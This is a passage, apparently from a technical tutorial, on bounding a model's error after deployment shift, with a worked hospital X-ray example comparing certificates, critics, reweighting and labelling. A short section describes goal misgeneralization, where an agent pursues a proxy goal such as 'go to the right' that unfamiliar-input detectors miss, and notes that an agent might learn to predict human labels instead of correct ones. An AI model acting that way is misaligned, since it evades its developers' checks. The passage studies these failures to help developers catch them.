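Priye and colleagues also applied their method to calls to software tools made by the language model Qwen2.5-14B. About 83% of the calls were correct. With a target of 80% correct calls, the certified predictor let through 79% of all calls, and with a target of 90% it let through only 17%. The experiment covered single calls with no shift, so it doesn't show what happens over a long task or in a new environment. Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work, because their method would need a definition of disagreement for free text.

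Agents can also fail in a way that detectors of unfamiliar inputs may miss. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A standard example is the video game CoinRun, where the agent should reach a coin that is always at the far right of the level during training. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent ignores it.

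*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. Even labels that are always correct may not determine which goal an agent has learned. If the correct label and the label a human engineer would give never differ in training, an agent might learn to predict either one.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests whether an agent can avoid such failures in CoinRun by asking an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. In its experiments, sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did not reliably detect the problem. A simple rule worked better, in which the agent asked for help if it had spent a long time on a level without solving it. This rule reacts to the failure itself, so it would be too late in any task where the first mistake does the damage.

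In principle, a critic could do better here, because it is trained to find rules that agree on every training level and disagree on the new ones, as "go to the coin" and "go to the right" do. But a critic that uses the agent's internal features can find the "go to the coin" rule only if those features include the coin's position.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether an agent's training predicts its behaviour in new environments. It compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 new environments. Such predictions could warn a developer before deployment, whereas an alarm needs inputs from the new environment.

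### A worked decision

Suppose a hospital wants to use A's network at B. It has 1,000 labelled examples from A that the network has never seen, 5,000 unlabelled X-rays from B and enough money for B's doctors to label 200 patients. The network errs on 50 of A's 1,000 examples. At 95% confidence, the hospital could obtain these bounds:

| Option | Bound on the error at B | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
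| Reuse A's certificate | 6.3% | B has the same distribution as A |
| Train a critic | 28.2% if the critic finds an increase of 12 points, and at least 16.2% | The true increase in error is no larger than the critic's |
| Reweight A's examples | 8.3% if 200 examples remain, 10 of them errors | The labelling rule is the same and the weights are exact |
| Run an alarm | None | |
| Label 200 random patients at B | 8.3% with 10 errors, 14.8% with 21 | Future patients are like B's current ones |
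| Label 200 random patients under eighty | 8.3% with 10 errors, for these patients only | Future patients under eighty are like the current ones |

If the hospital instead assumed a limit of 10% on the total variation distance, the bound would be 16.3%.

The critic's bound is loose mainly because the data must be split between training the critic and measurement. If half of each sample trains the critic, 500 labelled X-rays from A and 2,500 unlabelled ones from B remain for measurement, and the margin is √(ln 20 · (2/500 + 1/5,000)), or 11.2 points. If the hospital still has the network's original training images, it can train the critic on those and keep all 1,000 labelled X-rays for measurement, which reduces the margin to 8.1 points.

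For the reweighting option, suppose no kind of patient is more than five times as common at B as at A. The hospital keeps each of A's examples with a probability proportional to how much more common that kind of patient is at B. On average, a fifth of the examples remain. If the weights were exact and the labelling rule were the same at A and B, these 200 would be as good as 200 labels from B. But the hospital has to know or estimate the weights, and if A has no patients over eighty, no weighting can represent them.

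For the 200 new labels, the hospital draws patients at random from B and counts the network's errors. With 10 errors, the bound u is the error rate at which 10 or fewer errors would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ (200 choose i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to 10.

The solution is u = 8.3%. In the example from the first section, a tenth of B's patients are over eighty and the true error is 10.5%. The hospital would then expect about 21 errors, which give a bound of 14.8%.

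If the hospital requires an error of at most 10%, the network passes with 12 or fewer errors. A network passes about 80% of the time if its true error is 5%, but only 18% of the time if it is 8%. If its true error is above 10%, it passes less than 5% of the time, however much the two hospitals differ.

The hospital can still use the 5,000 unlabelled X-rays to decide which patients the certificate should cover. They would show that about 500 of B's patients are older than anyone at A. The hospital could send these patients to a doctor and spend all 200 labels on the rest, on whom the network errs 5% of the time. The expected bound would then be about 8.3% for the nine tenths of patients that the network serves. The hospital must fix this rule before it sees the labels, because otherwise it could choose whichever group happened to have few errors.

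Splitting the labels evenly between the two age groups would expose the problem with older patients, because the network would err on about 60 of the 100. But the combined bound for all patients would be about 17%, looser than the 14.8% from a simple random sample.

The hospital should use all 200 labels for the certificate and run a label-free alarm afterwards. If it saved half of them for monitoring and found 5 errors in the other 100, the initial bound would be 10.2% instead of 8.3%, and the saved labels would catch a later rise in error from 5% to 7.5% only about one time in five. The hospital also needs a budget for new labels at regular intervals, because the alarm can't detect a change in how B's doctors diagnose the same X-rays.
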